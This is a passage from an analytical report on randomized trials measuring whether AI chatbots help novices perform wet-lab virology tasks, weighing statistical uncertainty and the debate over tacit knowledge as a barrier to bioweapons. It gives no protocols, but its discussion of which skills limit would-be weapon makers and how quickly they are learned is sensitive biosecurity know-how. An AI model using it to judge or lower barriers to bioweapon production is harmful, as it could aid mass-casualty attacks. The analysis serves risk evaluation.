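### The criterion changes the count

Taken at face value, the results mean that for every 100 novices, 14 more can do cell culture, 6 more can produce the virus, 3 fewer can do the cloning and 1 fewer can do all three. These figures come from the same people using the same models for the same eight weeks, and a newspaper could accurately report any of them as the trial's finding.

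The gains on single tasks didn't increase the number of people who completed all three. Fourteen people in the AI group produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group. All of them had already succeeded at cell culture, so cloning was the only other task they needed. Four of the 14 in the AI group had completed it, compared with five of the nine in the internet group.

Multiplying the success rates for the single tasks underestimated the success rate for the core sequence. Active Site explains the low rate on the sequence as the product of the three separate rates, which is correct only if success at each task is independent of success at the others. The product would be about 2% with AI and 1% without it, but the measured rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Some people were evidently good at all three tasks, and the rule that cell culture came before virus production also linked success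 at those two tasks. Multiplying rates from separate trials could therefore put the number of capable people several times too low.

Even within one task, the result depends on the threshold the researchers choose. More people reached the cloning milestone of one product with few errors when they had AI than when they didn't (22 against 18), but fewer met the success criterion of two flawless products (12 against 14). Which count is relevant depends on how many errors the real task would allow.

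In the virus production task, ten people in each group reached the milestone, but the AI group was ahead in the analysis of steps, where the researchers used a lower cutoff on the same measurement. Fourteen people with AI completed the task, so at least four of them did so without reaching the milestone. This was possible because the final criterion measured something different.

For one person working alone, completing the whole sequence is the most relevant criterion, because failing any task means failing overall. Active Site chose it as the main outcome for this reason. A group can divide the work, so it may be enough for one member to culture cells and another to clone. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their volunteers apart because they were interested in isolated individuals, and they note that researchers would have to study groups separately. If groups are the main worry, the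 14 additional people per 100 who could do cell culture matter more, though cloning would still stop most groups.

Under either assumption, results on the intermediate steps don't measure how many more people can complete the whole task. Like the fall in critical mistakes in Anthropic's virology trial, they may show that people are getting closer to success.

Completing all three core tasks was the strictest criterion in the trial, but it was still easier than a complete project. For safety, the researchers designed the tasks so that the product of one could not be used in the next. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and used a virus that was easier to make than some that cause disease. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the successful participants could carry out a complete project or set up their own laboratory. The nine people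 who completed the core tasks had shown three of the necessary skills, and some of them would presumably have failed at the full task. Nobody knows whether AI would make a larger or smaller difference to a complete project. It might help with planning and buying equipment, which the trial left out, or its mistakes might accumulate over the longer project.

### Later trials and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has also studied novices in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. It adds that people who interacted more with the model during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

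UK AISI gives no number of participants, success rates or details of a control group for these studies, so they can't show how many more people could do the tasks because of the AI. Some novices also succeeded without AI in both of the trials described above. The finding about heavier users could mean that the model helped those who asked it more, or that people who got further in the experiment had more to ask about. It also differs from what Hong and colleagues found, although the different tasks could explain that. UK AISI says it aims to release more of these results.

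The institute does report a figure for a related desk-based trial, in which people without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI checked in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols work. This is a good test of the protocols, and it makes the criterion of success more meaningful than a quiz score. As with other desk-based trials, however, the result doesn't show whether the novices could carry out what they wrote. UK AISI also doesn't give the baseline success rate needed to convert the odds ratio into a number of additional people.

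As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of a 2026 model. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial as AI develops, and it wants to extend the method to people with more training, such as PhD students. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants in 2025. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift, but they base this prediction on tests of the models' advice rather than on trials of novices using it.

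*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The model worked in a simulated laboratory without a novice, so the evaluation doesn't measure uplift. It could still be relevant to how many people become capable in the long run, because someone with access to an automated laboratory may not need hands-on skills.

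UK AISI commissioned a randomized trial about as large as Active Site's, with 157 participants, between September 2025 and January 2026. But RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which reports that trial, covers computer security and involves no laboratory work. Among laboratory trials with full published results, the newest models tested are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both in Active Site's trial. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Opus 4.1 in the final week.

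## Tacit knowledge as a barrier

In Active Site's trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. Rodriguez and colleagues describe two common explanations. Some people concluded that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how gained from practice or a mentor that written instructions don't fully convey. Others concluded that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. These explanations lead to very different expectations about how many people will become capable, because better models will give better advice but may do little for someone who lacks know-how that no advice can supply.

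### Where the idea comes from

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, developed the concept of tacit knowledge in the mid-20th century and summed it up in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell." His reasons were partly political. According to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), he wanted to keep governments from planning science. He argued that much of what scientists know is too personal to write down, so officials can't possess it and shouldn't try to direct research.

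Sociologists later used the concept to explain why scientists have trouble repeating each other's experiments. Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None got it to work from written instructions alone. They succeeded only after visits or long conversations with people who already had one running.

A widely used definition of tacit knowledge comes from a chapter on nuclear weapons that MacKenzie wrote with Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put fully into words, so people can't pass it on effectively through documents or files alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle, which people don't teach children by giving them a list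 of instructions.

Much of the dispute about AI depends on whether tacit knowledge has simply not been written down yet or cannot be written down at all. Somebody might still write down the first kind, and a language model could then learn it, but more text will never help with the second. Tsoukas, writing about management research, takes the stricter view. He argues that Polanyi meant knowledge that could not be put into words at all, and that researchers were wrong to treat it as knowledge that could be converted into words.

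### Skill, judgment and facts that are hard to find

People who write about biological weapons use "tacit knowledge" for at least three different things. One is manual skill, such as keeping a sample sterile. Another is judgment in troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. The term also covers facts that are merely hard to find, because the people who know them never thought to write them down or put them somewhere obscure. (Collins made a related distinction between knowledge that people leave unspoken for social reasons, knowledge held in the body, and knowledge that a person absorbs only by living in a society.)

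Some of the best-known examples of tacit knowledge are facts. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes Moscow physicists who measured the quality of sapphire with a precision that Western laboratories couldn't reproduce for years. The Russian papers mentioned a greasy film on the threads that held the samples, but not where the grease came from. The Western researchers later learned that one member of the Moscow group sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had full information on how to build centrifuges but still lost a significant number of them because the technicians didn't know to take a simple precaution. The engineers discovered it by trial and error.

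Either discovery can be stated in a sentence, and a language model can repeat it once somebody has published it. AI's advantage is clearest with facts of this kind. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and getting all the information put together, and having to search for the pieces oneself, probably without success. A chatbot may well be enough for a novice who lacks only facts, but manual skill and judgment are harder to supply.

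### The argument and its limits

The argument that tacit knowledge limits uplift has three premises: a hazardous task requires tacit knowledge, text can't convey that knowledge, and AI systems help people through text. It follows that an AI system can't make a person capable if they lack the tacit knowledge. Many people then conclude that AI makes few additional people capable.

That last step doesn't follow, because someone who has worked in a laboratory for years may already have the skill and judgment and need only some facts or a plan, which an AI can provide. Taken strictly, the argument implies that the people who become capable will be those with training, but not how many there will be. A trial with novices would miss any uplift among the biologists with doctorates in Righetti's model, however large it was.

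The argument also assumes that people can't acquire the knowledge on their own in a reasonable time. But people can acquire tacit knowledge through practice, which doesn't require a mentor or a text. Whether the barrier holds therefore depends on how long the skills take to learn, as well as on whether anyone can describe them.

### The case that the work requires it

The most detailed evidence comes from nuclear weapons. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already understood in principle how an atomic bomb would work, and some thought the rest would be easy. According to MacKenzie, the first plans provided for fewer than 40 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had taken on extra work but mostly because one practical task after another had proved difficult.

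Much of what Los Alamos lacked was new science rather than tacit knowledge. Later cases separate the two better. Dennis cites Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, where the first two test devices failed even though the designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. They were also trying new designs, which made failure more likely. The Soviet Union had stolen plans but still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken without any. Dennis also reports that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that only about 50 people had reached that level even at the height of the Cold War.

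For biology, the leading advocate of this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she says analysts were wrong to infer from easy access to equipment that weapons would be easy to produce. She looked for the real obstacle by collecting an oral history of the American and Soviet programs.

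One case in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce. The factory received detailed protocols and samples, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years, including three spent adapting the process to the factory's own equipment, staff and surroundings, and the resulting weapon was still not quite the same as the original.

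She concludes that tacit knowledge resides in teams and organizations as well as in individuals. Teams develop knowledge that no single member fully has, and it tends to disappear when they split up. Organizations have working habits that help or hinder everyone in them. If all three are necessary, no one person can have enough, and the number of individuals who could produce a complete weapon alone is about zero with or without AI.

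*Tacit Knowledge*, a 2026 essay by Olvera, adds the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed nobody, because several steps that may have looked right on paper had gone wrong. A reader who had worked with DNA commented that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that others might not repeat its mistakes. Either a lack of tacit knowledge or unusual incompetence could explain this single failure, so the case can't settle much.

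### The case that it requires less

The Stepnogorsk factory had to produce a weapon for an army, but someone who wants to do harm might accept something much cruder. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who think tacit knowledge matters a great deal, concede that they can't rule out simpler routes to a crude nuclear weapon that works. They add that newcomers can learn from earlier programs how hard the task is, and that people can bring relevant skills from civilian industry. The point about civilian skills seems even stronger in biology, because ordinary research and medicine train a great many people.

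Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that safety assessments are mistaken to assume that developing a biological weapon requires skills that people can't easily put into words. In a later version for RAND, they support this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can do such work without a mentor, but it concerns chemistry, where nothing has to be kept alive. A person who succeeded is also much easier to find than the people who tried and gave up, so the case doesn't show how often people who try succeed.

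SecureBio published the most systematic criticism in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four others, argue that the term lumps easy skills together with very hard ones and so makes the barrier look higher than it is. They arrange the skills by how long people take to acquire them:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
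| Carrying out a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills that a very large number of people can learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a synthetic biology competition.

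Those students had teachers and working laboratories, so the figures show only that people can learn the skills with that support. SecureBio's scientists estimated the times in the table from their own experience. Active Site's trial is a partial check on those estimates because its participants had no teacher. Olvera's opening example of a skill that is harder than it sounds is pipetting, and many participants struggled with it at first. So few met the standard that on the second day the researchers introduced a lower one for moving on to other tasks. By the end, 122 of the 153 participants had met the full standard, which fits SecureBio's estimate of weeks without supervision.

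Cell culture is a better test because Hong and colleagues had expected tacit knowledge to make it hard. People traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells sterile and how to judge by eye whether they are healthy. Yet more than half of the people who had the internet but no AI succeeded within eight weeks, far more than the researchers had anticipated. They accept that this challenges their assumption.

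This does not refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that most assessments look only at the first stage of making a weapon. Each later stage requires other skills and adds new ways for the product to fail. She and SecureBio disagree partly about what the task is. The trial favors SecureBio if success means carrying out a standard procedure in a good laboratory. But no trial has tested the premise for a complete weapon, where the historical programs remain the main evidence.

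### What text can convey, and what video can

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two reasons to doubt that AI can make up for missing experience. Novices can't tell whether its advice is right, and even perfect instructions don't give anyone skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions. Some personal knowledge is unconscious, so an expert may pass it on to a colleague without either noticing. Such knowledge would presumably be absent from the expert writing used to train a model.

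Others think the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argue that communications technology has already eroded parts of the barrier. But they also warn that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts people's perception of the threat, so they don't side with SecureBio. A passage quoted by Nature describes tacit knowledge as potentially "an important limiting factor" for unskilled people. They were writing eight years before ChatGPT, about scientists sharing more and more of their methods, including on video.

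Both groups in Active Site's trial found YouTube the most helpful resource, which supports the premise that text is a poor way to teach manual skill. But video is also an impersonal way to pass on knowledge, because anyone can copy and watch it. If novices learned sterile technique from YouTube, what they learned was never fully tacit by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. Anyone with an internet connection can already watch such videos, so they raise the number of people who are capable without AI and leave fewer for an AI to add.

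AI is also becoming less limited to text. Participants in the 2025 trial could already show the models photographs. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, that tests how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Interpreting these requires something close to the judgment that novices lack. A good score would show that the AI can interpret results, but a novice would still have to produce results worth interpreting and know what to photograph.

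Equipment can also replace tacit skill. Dennis describes a common technique for copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and users now only have to learn to operate it. Olvera found that even the most skeptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected AI-guided laboratory robots to replace such skills much more widely one day. Experts still have to calibrate today's automated laboratories for each new kind of work.

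### Bad advice in the cloning task

If a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back, AI should have helped least with manual work and most with desk work. Active Site's results point weakly the other way. The AI group had its largest lead in cell culture and fell behind only in cloning, which includes a step that people can do entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, examined that computer step in November 2026. One of them, Nelly Mak, also worked on SecureBio's essay. Before cloning anything in the laboratory, participants had to choose the right combination of materials from a list, and a method that suited it. This required no manual skill, and the researchers had expected language models to be especially good at it.

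In the AI group, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and 56 of those requests were originally coded as correct. Only 12 people finished the task. The other 44 people whose requests were coded as correct therefore seemed to have had everything they needed but failed at the bench, as the tacit-knowledge argument predicts.

But many of the 56 had requested several candidates, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' laboratory notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right combination but the wrong method.

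| AI group, cloning task | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a wrong choice | 4 | 31 |
| Made a choice that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Made a choice that could work, but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Successes as a share of workable choices | 21% | 41% |

The number of successes is the same, but there is now a different explanation for the failures. Most of the people who requested materials and failed were attempting something that could not have worked at any level of manual skill. Transcripts of their conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice. At least part of the failure therefore came from bad advice, which a better model could correct, rather than from a lack of manual skill.

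Rodriguez and colleagues say only that novices' success rate at the bench work could be as high as 41%. The 29 people who chose the right materials may have been more careful or more able than the other 31, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. All 31 might have failed at the bench even with the right materials, in which case better advice would not have helped any of them succeed.

Bench skill may even have helped people choose the right materials. Participants could submit their products for analysis, get results within a day and try again. Someone who chose the wrong materials but did good bench work would get a product, learn that it was the wrong one and reconsider the materials. If their bench work was also poor, they might have nothing to submit and never discover that the materials were wrong. Because the recoding used each person's last attempt, skilled people were more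 likely to end up among the 29.

The recoding also covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether people with AI chose worse than they would have without it. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people finished the cloning, so at least 14 found a workable choice without a chatbot. Of the 29 people in the AI group who chose correctly, 17 still failed, probably because they lacked skill, judgment or time.

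The reanalysis strongly supports one part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. She wrote that novices wouldn't be able to recognize critical errors in an AI's guidance, and many of these novices were still using the wrong materials when they gave up or the eight weeks ran out. But this weakness matters less as the errors become rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models had performed much less well on poorly written questions, which are the kind a novice is likely to ask.

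### What each view predicts as models improve

On Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, as models improve, more novices will choose the right materials and then fail at the lab work, or at a later stage that no trial has included. Scores on desk-based tests will keep rising while the number of novices who can complete a hazardous task hardly changes. The people AI makes newly capable would mostly be those who already have training, and they would probably have to work in teams.

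SecureBio's view implies that the number of additional people an AI system makes capable will rise as its advice improves, until manual skill becomes the limit. That limit may not be very low, because novices can learn the basic skills within weeks. The increase could also be sudden, because correcting the last piece of bad advice would enable everyone who could already do the other steps to complete the task.

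Dennis takes a position between these. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program but will make it fail more often, cost more and take longer. If the same is true of individuals, how many are capable depends on their time and money. An AI that prevents wasted attempts would then add people who would otherwise have run out of either. The faster progress in cell culture among people with AI fits this view. The number would also grow as manufacturers build more skills into equipment, even if language models stopped improving.

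A new trial of the cloning task with a 2026 model could help decide between these views if it had a control group and recorded what people used as well as what they requested. If nearly everyone with AI made a workable choice but only about 12 in 77 finished, manual skill and judgment would be the barrier. If many more finished than in the control group, bad advice would have been preventing novices from finishing work they were able to do.

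## What a handful of successes can show

In Active Site's trial, only nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Any estimate of how many more people the AI made capable depends on those nine.

Each person in the AI group accounts for 1.3 percentage points of its success rate, or about 13,000 people in a reference population of a million. Active Site acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The first row of this table shows the actual result, and the others show what the result would have been if a few people had done better or worse.

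| Completed with AI (of 77) | Completed without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.79 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.48 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.97 | 3.8 |

Only four people have a different result in the last row, but there the AI nearly doubles the success rate instead of lowering it by a fifth.

Hong and colleagues express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the risk ratio of 0.79, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with an AI that cuts the number of people who finish by about three-quarters, and with one that multiplies it by more than two and a half.

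Estimating the number of additional people requires the percentage-point difference, which was −1.4, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. For every 100 novices like these, the AI might reduce the number able to finish the core tasks by about 10 or increase it by about 7. Seven in 100 is 70,000 per million, so a measured difference close to zero is still compatible with many additional people.

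The baseline is uncertain too. Five of 76 people succeeded, or 6.6%, but that result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. An estimate that multiplies 6.6% by the size of a population should therefore also be calculated with 3% and 14%.

Even if nobody in a group of 76 had succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 4%, or nearly 40,000 people per million. If the baseline rate were 0.01%, researchers would have to test 10,000 people to expect one success.

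### What "no significant difference" means

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks (p = 0.759). Nine people completed them, four of whom were in the AI group. The p-value means that if the AI made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put four or more of them in the AI group about 76% of the time.

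The researchers first planned a test based on an approximation that works badly when few people succeed. Before they learned who had used AI, they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which is calculated from the possible ways of dividing the successes between the groups. With nine successes in all, at least eight would have had to be in the AI group to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Seven in the AI group and two in the other would not have been enough (p = 0.09), even though the risk ratio would have been about 3.5.

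So "no significant difference" means that the researchers couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. It doesn't mean that the AI made nobody capable.

The data do count against a very large effect. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 percentage points, far above the 6.9 at the top of the interval. The same plan implied a risk ratio of about 2.1, which is well inside the interval for the ratio. Both can be true because the measured baseline was only about a third of the assumed one, so doubling it would add far fewer people. The trial therefore ruled out the expected increase in the number of people, but not the expected ratio.

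Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test before they claim that a model is safe. In this test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the study counts how many people succeed, the limit would be set in percentage points. Active Site's data would pass with a limit of 10 points but not with a limit of 2, which is 20,000 people per million.

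Some developers draw conclusions that their data can't support. One trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested whether the company's Beam model gave novices more help than another model, Kimi K3, in planning a hazardous virology task. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the results were not statistically significant. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A sample like that can't establish whether uplift is present or absent.

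People can also mistake noise for a trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compiles uplift estimates for successive models. The estimates seem to rise toward a doubling, then fall with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper warns that both movements may be noise, because the samples were small and the estimates had no confidence intervals.

### The chance of missing a real effect

A trial's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the true effect is of a given size. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90%. They simulated the three core tasks with the success rates they expected and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group.

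| Task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Measured without AI | Measured with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the simulation, the AI helped most with cloning and least with cell culture. In the actual study, the AI group did worse than the group without AI at cloning and had its largest lead in cell culture. (The simulation's 53% success rate for cell culture without AI is close to the measured rate, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that the measured rate was much higher than they had anticipated.) Cloning disrupted the plan most, because people without AI succeeded at it less than a third as often as expected and it was required to complete the sequence.

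Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, most of them experts in biosecurity or virology, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for the core tasks was 12% without AI and 27% with it.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the success rate they had measured without AI. They described possible effects as odds ratios, the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. In the internet group, 5 people succeeded and 71 failed, so the odds were 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 0.14, a success rate of 12.3%, and an odds ratio of 3 would raise the success rate to 17.4%.

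If the AI had enabled about 6 more novices in 100 to finish (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had about 36% power to detect the effect, so the researchers would have missed it almost two times in three. If it had enabled 11 more in 100 (an odds ratio of 3), power would have been 73%, and they would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. With nine successes, only a split of eight to one or nine to zero would have been significant, and eight to one is a risk ratio of almost 8. A trial like this can therefore detect a modest effect only when chance exaggerates it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when social and behavioral scientists repeat a study, they typically find an effect less than half as large as the original.

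Partly for this reason, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a much stricter threshold, p < 0.005, for new claims about AI. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the threshold at 0.05 and want 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A stricter threshold lowers power unless researchers recruit more people, so the two recommendations conflict when the number of participants is fixed. For a head count, the interval around the difference matters more than either threshold, and both guides recommend reporting it.

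Recruiting more people is expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026). But a second trial of the same size would probably detect a large effect, such as the gain of 15 percentage points that METR gives as an example of what a future trial might find.

### Pooling the tasks

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so Hong and colleagues used more of their existing data. Participants had 279 successes across the five separate tasks, which the researchers combined in a statistical model.

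The model starts with 765 results, a success or a failure for each of the 153 people on each of the five tasks. It includes a difficulty for each task and a skill level for each person, so a person's success at one task raises their predicted chance of success at the others. Without the skill levels, the model would treat five results from one person as if they came from five different people, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

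The model also includes an effect of AI on each task and assumes that the five effects are similar, an approach called partial pooling. RNA measurement had eight successes with AI and five without, which alone give a risk ratio of 1.58, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 4.43. The model pulls uncertain estimates like this one toward the average for all five tasks, most strongly where the data are weakest.

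Hong and colleagues then used the model to simulate results for both groups and compared the simulated success rates. They did this for the core sequence and for a "typical" task, meaning a new task that resembles the five in the trial, attempted by new people.

The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with weak initial assumptions about which values are plausible. Its results have credible intervals instead of confidence intervals. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside a 95% credible interval.

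| What the ratio describes | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Type of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Confidence |
| Completing all three core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Credible |
| Succeeding at a typical task, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Credible |

The interval for the raw counts, which concerns finishing the whole sequence, and the interval for a typical single task both end at 2.62 by coincidence. Active Site's account for general readers also makes the figures easy to confuse. It reports completion rates of 5% and 7% and then an uplift "between 0.69x and 2.4x", which matches the pooled model's interval for the core tasks. The interval for the raw counts is much wider.

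### A typical task is not the whole sequence

Pooling makes the estimate much more precise. The top of the raw interval for the core tasks is 11 times the bottom, while the top of the pooled interval is about 3.4 times the bottom.

The gain in precision comes from assuming that AI has similar effects on different tasks. Fewer people finished the core sequence with AI than without it, but the pooled model estimates that AI raises the completion rate by about a third. Because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, the model treats much of that group's shortfall on the sequence as chance. The model's estimated probability that AI raises the completion rate at all is 77.8%.

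That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with everything. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave participants bad advice about cloning, the task that stopped most of the people who had succeeded at cell culture. If AI was unhelpful with cloning, its success with cell culture is poor evidence of how much it helps with cloning, and the pooled estimate for the whole sequence is probably too high.

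The data can't settle whether the assumption is right. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. The versions with individual skill levels did far better than those without. But among those with skill levels, pooling the effects of AI made almost no difference (the scores were −309.0 with pooling and −310.8 without, where higher is better). The four versions gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks.

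The five tasks are also less separate than the model implies. Participants had to complete cell culture before attempting virus production, so a group that did better at the first had more people who could attempt the second. The AI group's success rate in virus production was about 1.5 times the internet group's. Among those who had succeeded at cell culture, the rates were 26% for the AI group and 21% for the internet group, a ratio of about 1.2. Some of the AI group's lead in virus production may therefore be its lead in cell culture counted again. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on one task from the effect of having completed an earlier one.

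The ratio of 1.42 for a typical task can't be converted to a head count, because a typical task has no fixed baseline. It would mean 23 more able people per 100 on a task as easy as cell culture, where 55.3% succeeded without AI, but 3 more on one as hard as RNA measurement. Hong and colleagues suggest that their upper limit of about 2.6 can give an empirical basis to policy discussions that had relied mostly on theory. The limit is useful evidence against claims that the models of 2025 made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at ordinary laboratory tasks, but it doesn't limit how many people could complete a whole project.

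The pooled analysis was also post hoc. The researchers devised it after the trial because so few people had succeeded. Researchers who have seen the results can, without meaning to, favor an analysis that makes the findings look more interesting. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by reporting all four versions of the model and publishing their code. But they decided to pool after a disappointing main result, so the estimate of 1.42 is best treated as a prediction for another trial to test. That trial could register the same model in advance.

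### How far people got

Hong and colleagues fitted another kind of model to the furthest step each person reached within each task, from never starting to full success. For each of the four tasks after pipetting, the model estimates a single odds ratio for getting further with AI. The probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across these tasks.

This approach uses information from people who never finished, which the success rates leave out. But it assumes that AI improves the odds by the same factor at every step. In cloning, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, where it fell behind. A single odds ratio averages these results, but the number of capable people depends only on the last step.

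Part of the data for this model is also doubtful. Rodriguez and colleagues' recoding of the cloning task cuts the number of people in the AI group who chose the correct materials from 56 to 33. Since they didn't recode the internet group, nobody knows whether a corrected analysis would show a smaller or larger advantage for AI.

The probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely it is that AI helped, not how much it helped, so even a tiny benefit can have a probability close to 1. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post about the trial, reports a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but that figure comes from the pooled model and describes success at a typical task.

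### Everyone assigned or only those who attended

Hong and colleagues analyzed success rates for two sets of people. The full analysis includes all 153 participants and counts dropouts as failures unless they had already succeeded. The per-protocol analysis includes only the 128 participants (64 from each group) who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early.

The choice of analysis makes almost no difference for the core tasks. The per-protocol analysis includes all nine people who completed them, and its success rates are 6.3% with AI and 7.8% without. Its risk ratio is 0.80 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.64) instead of 0.79.

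The choice matters more for cell culture. The AI group's lead grows from 13.6 percentage points in the full analysis (confidence interval −1.8 to 28.1) to 17.2 in the per-protocol analysis (1.5 to 31.8). The per-protocol result is the only statistically significant difference in success rates the trial found, and the researchers made 12 such comparisons without correcting for their number. They argue that each task reflects a distinct skill, so a correction would be too strict. But one significant result among 12 is weak evidence by itself. The AI group also progressed faster in cell culture, which makes the result somewhat more believable.

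The full analysis is better for estimating how many more people in a population become capable, because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. The per-protocol analysis leaves out 12 people from the internet group and 13 from the AI group, and the people who remain may not be comparable even though those numbers are similar. For example, the AI could have kept some struggling participants going while similar participants in the internet group gave up.

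The per-protocol rates would suit a reference population of people who persist, but nobody knows how large that population is. In the trial, 84% of participants met the per-protocol criteria, though they had a financial reason to keep coming.

The per-protocol analysis also leaves out four people, two from each group, who succeeded at cell culture but missed too many sessions. They had shown they could do the task, so a count of capable people should include them.

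## Whether trial participants stand for anyone else

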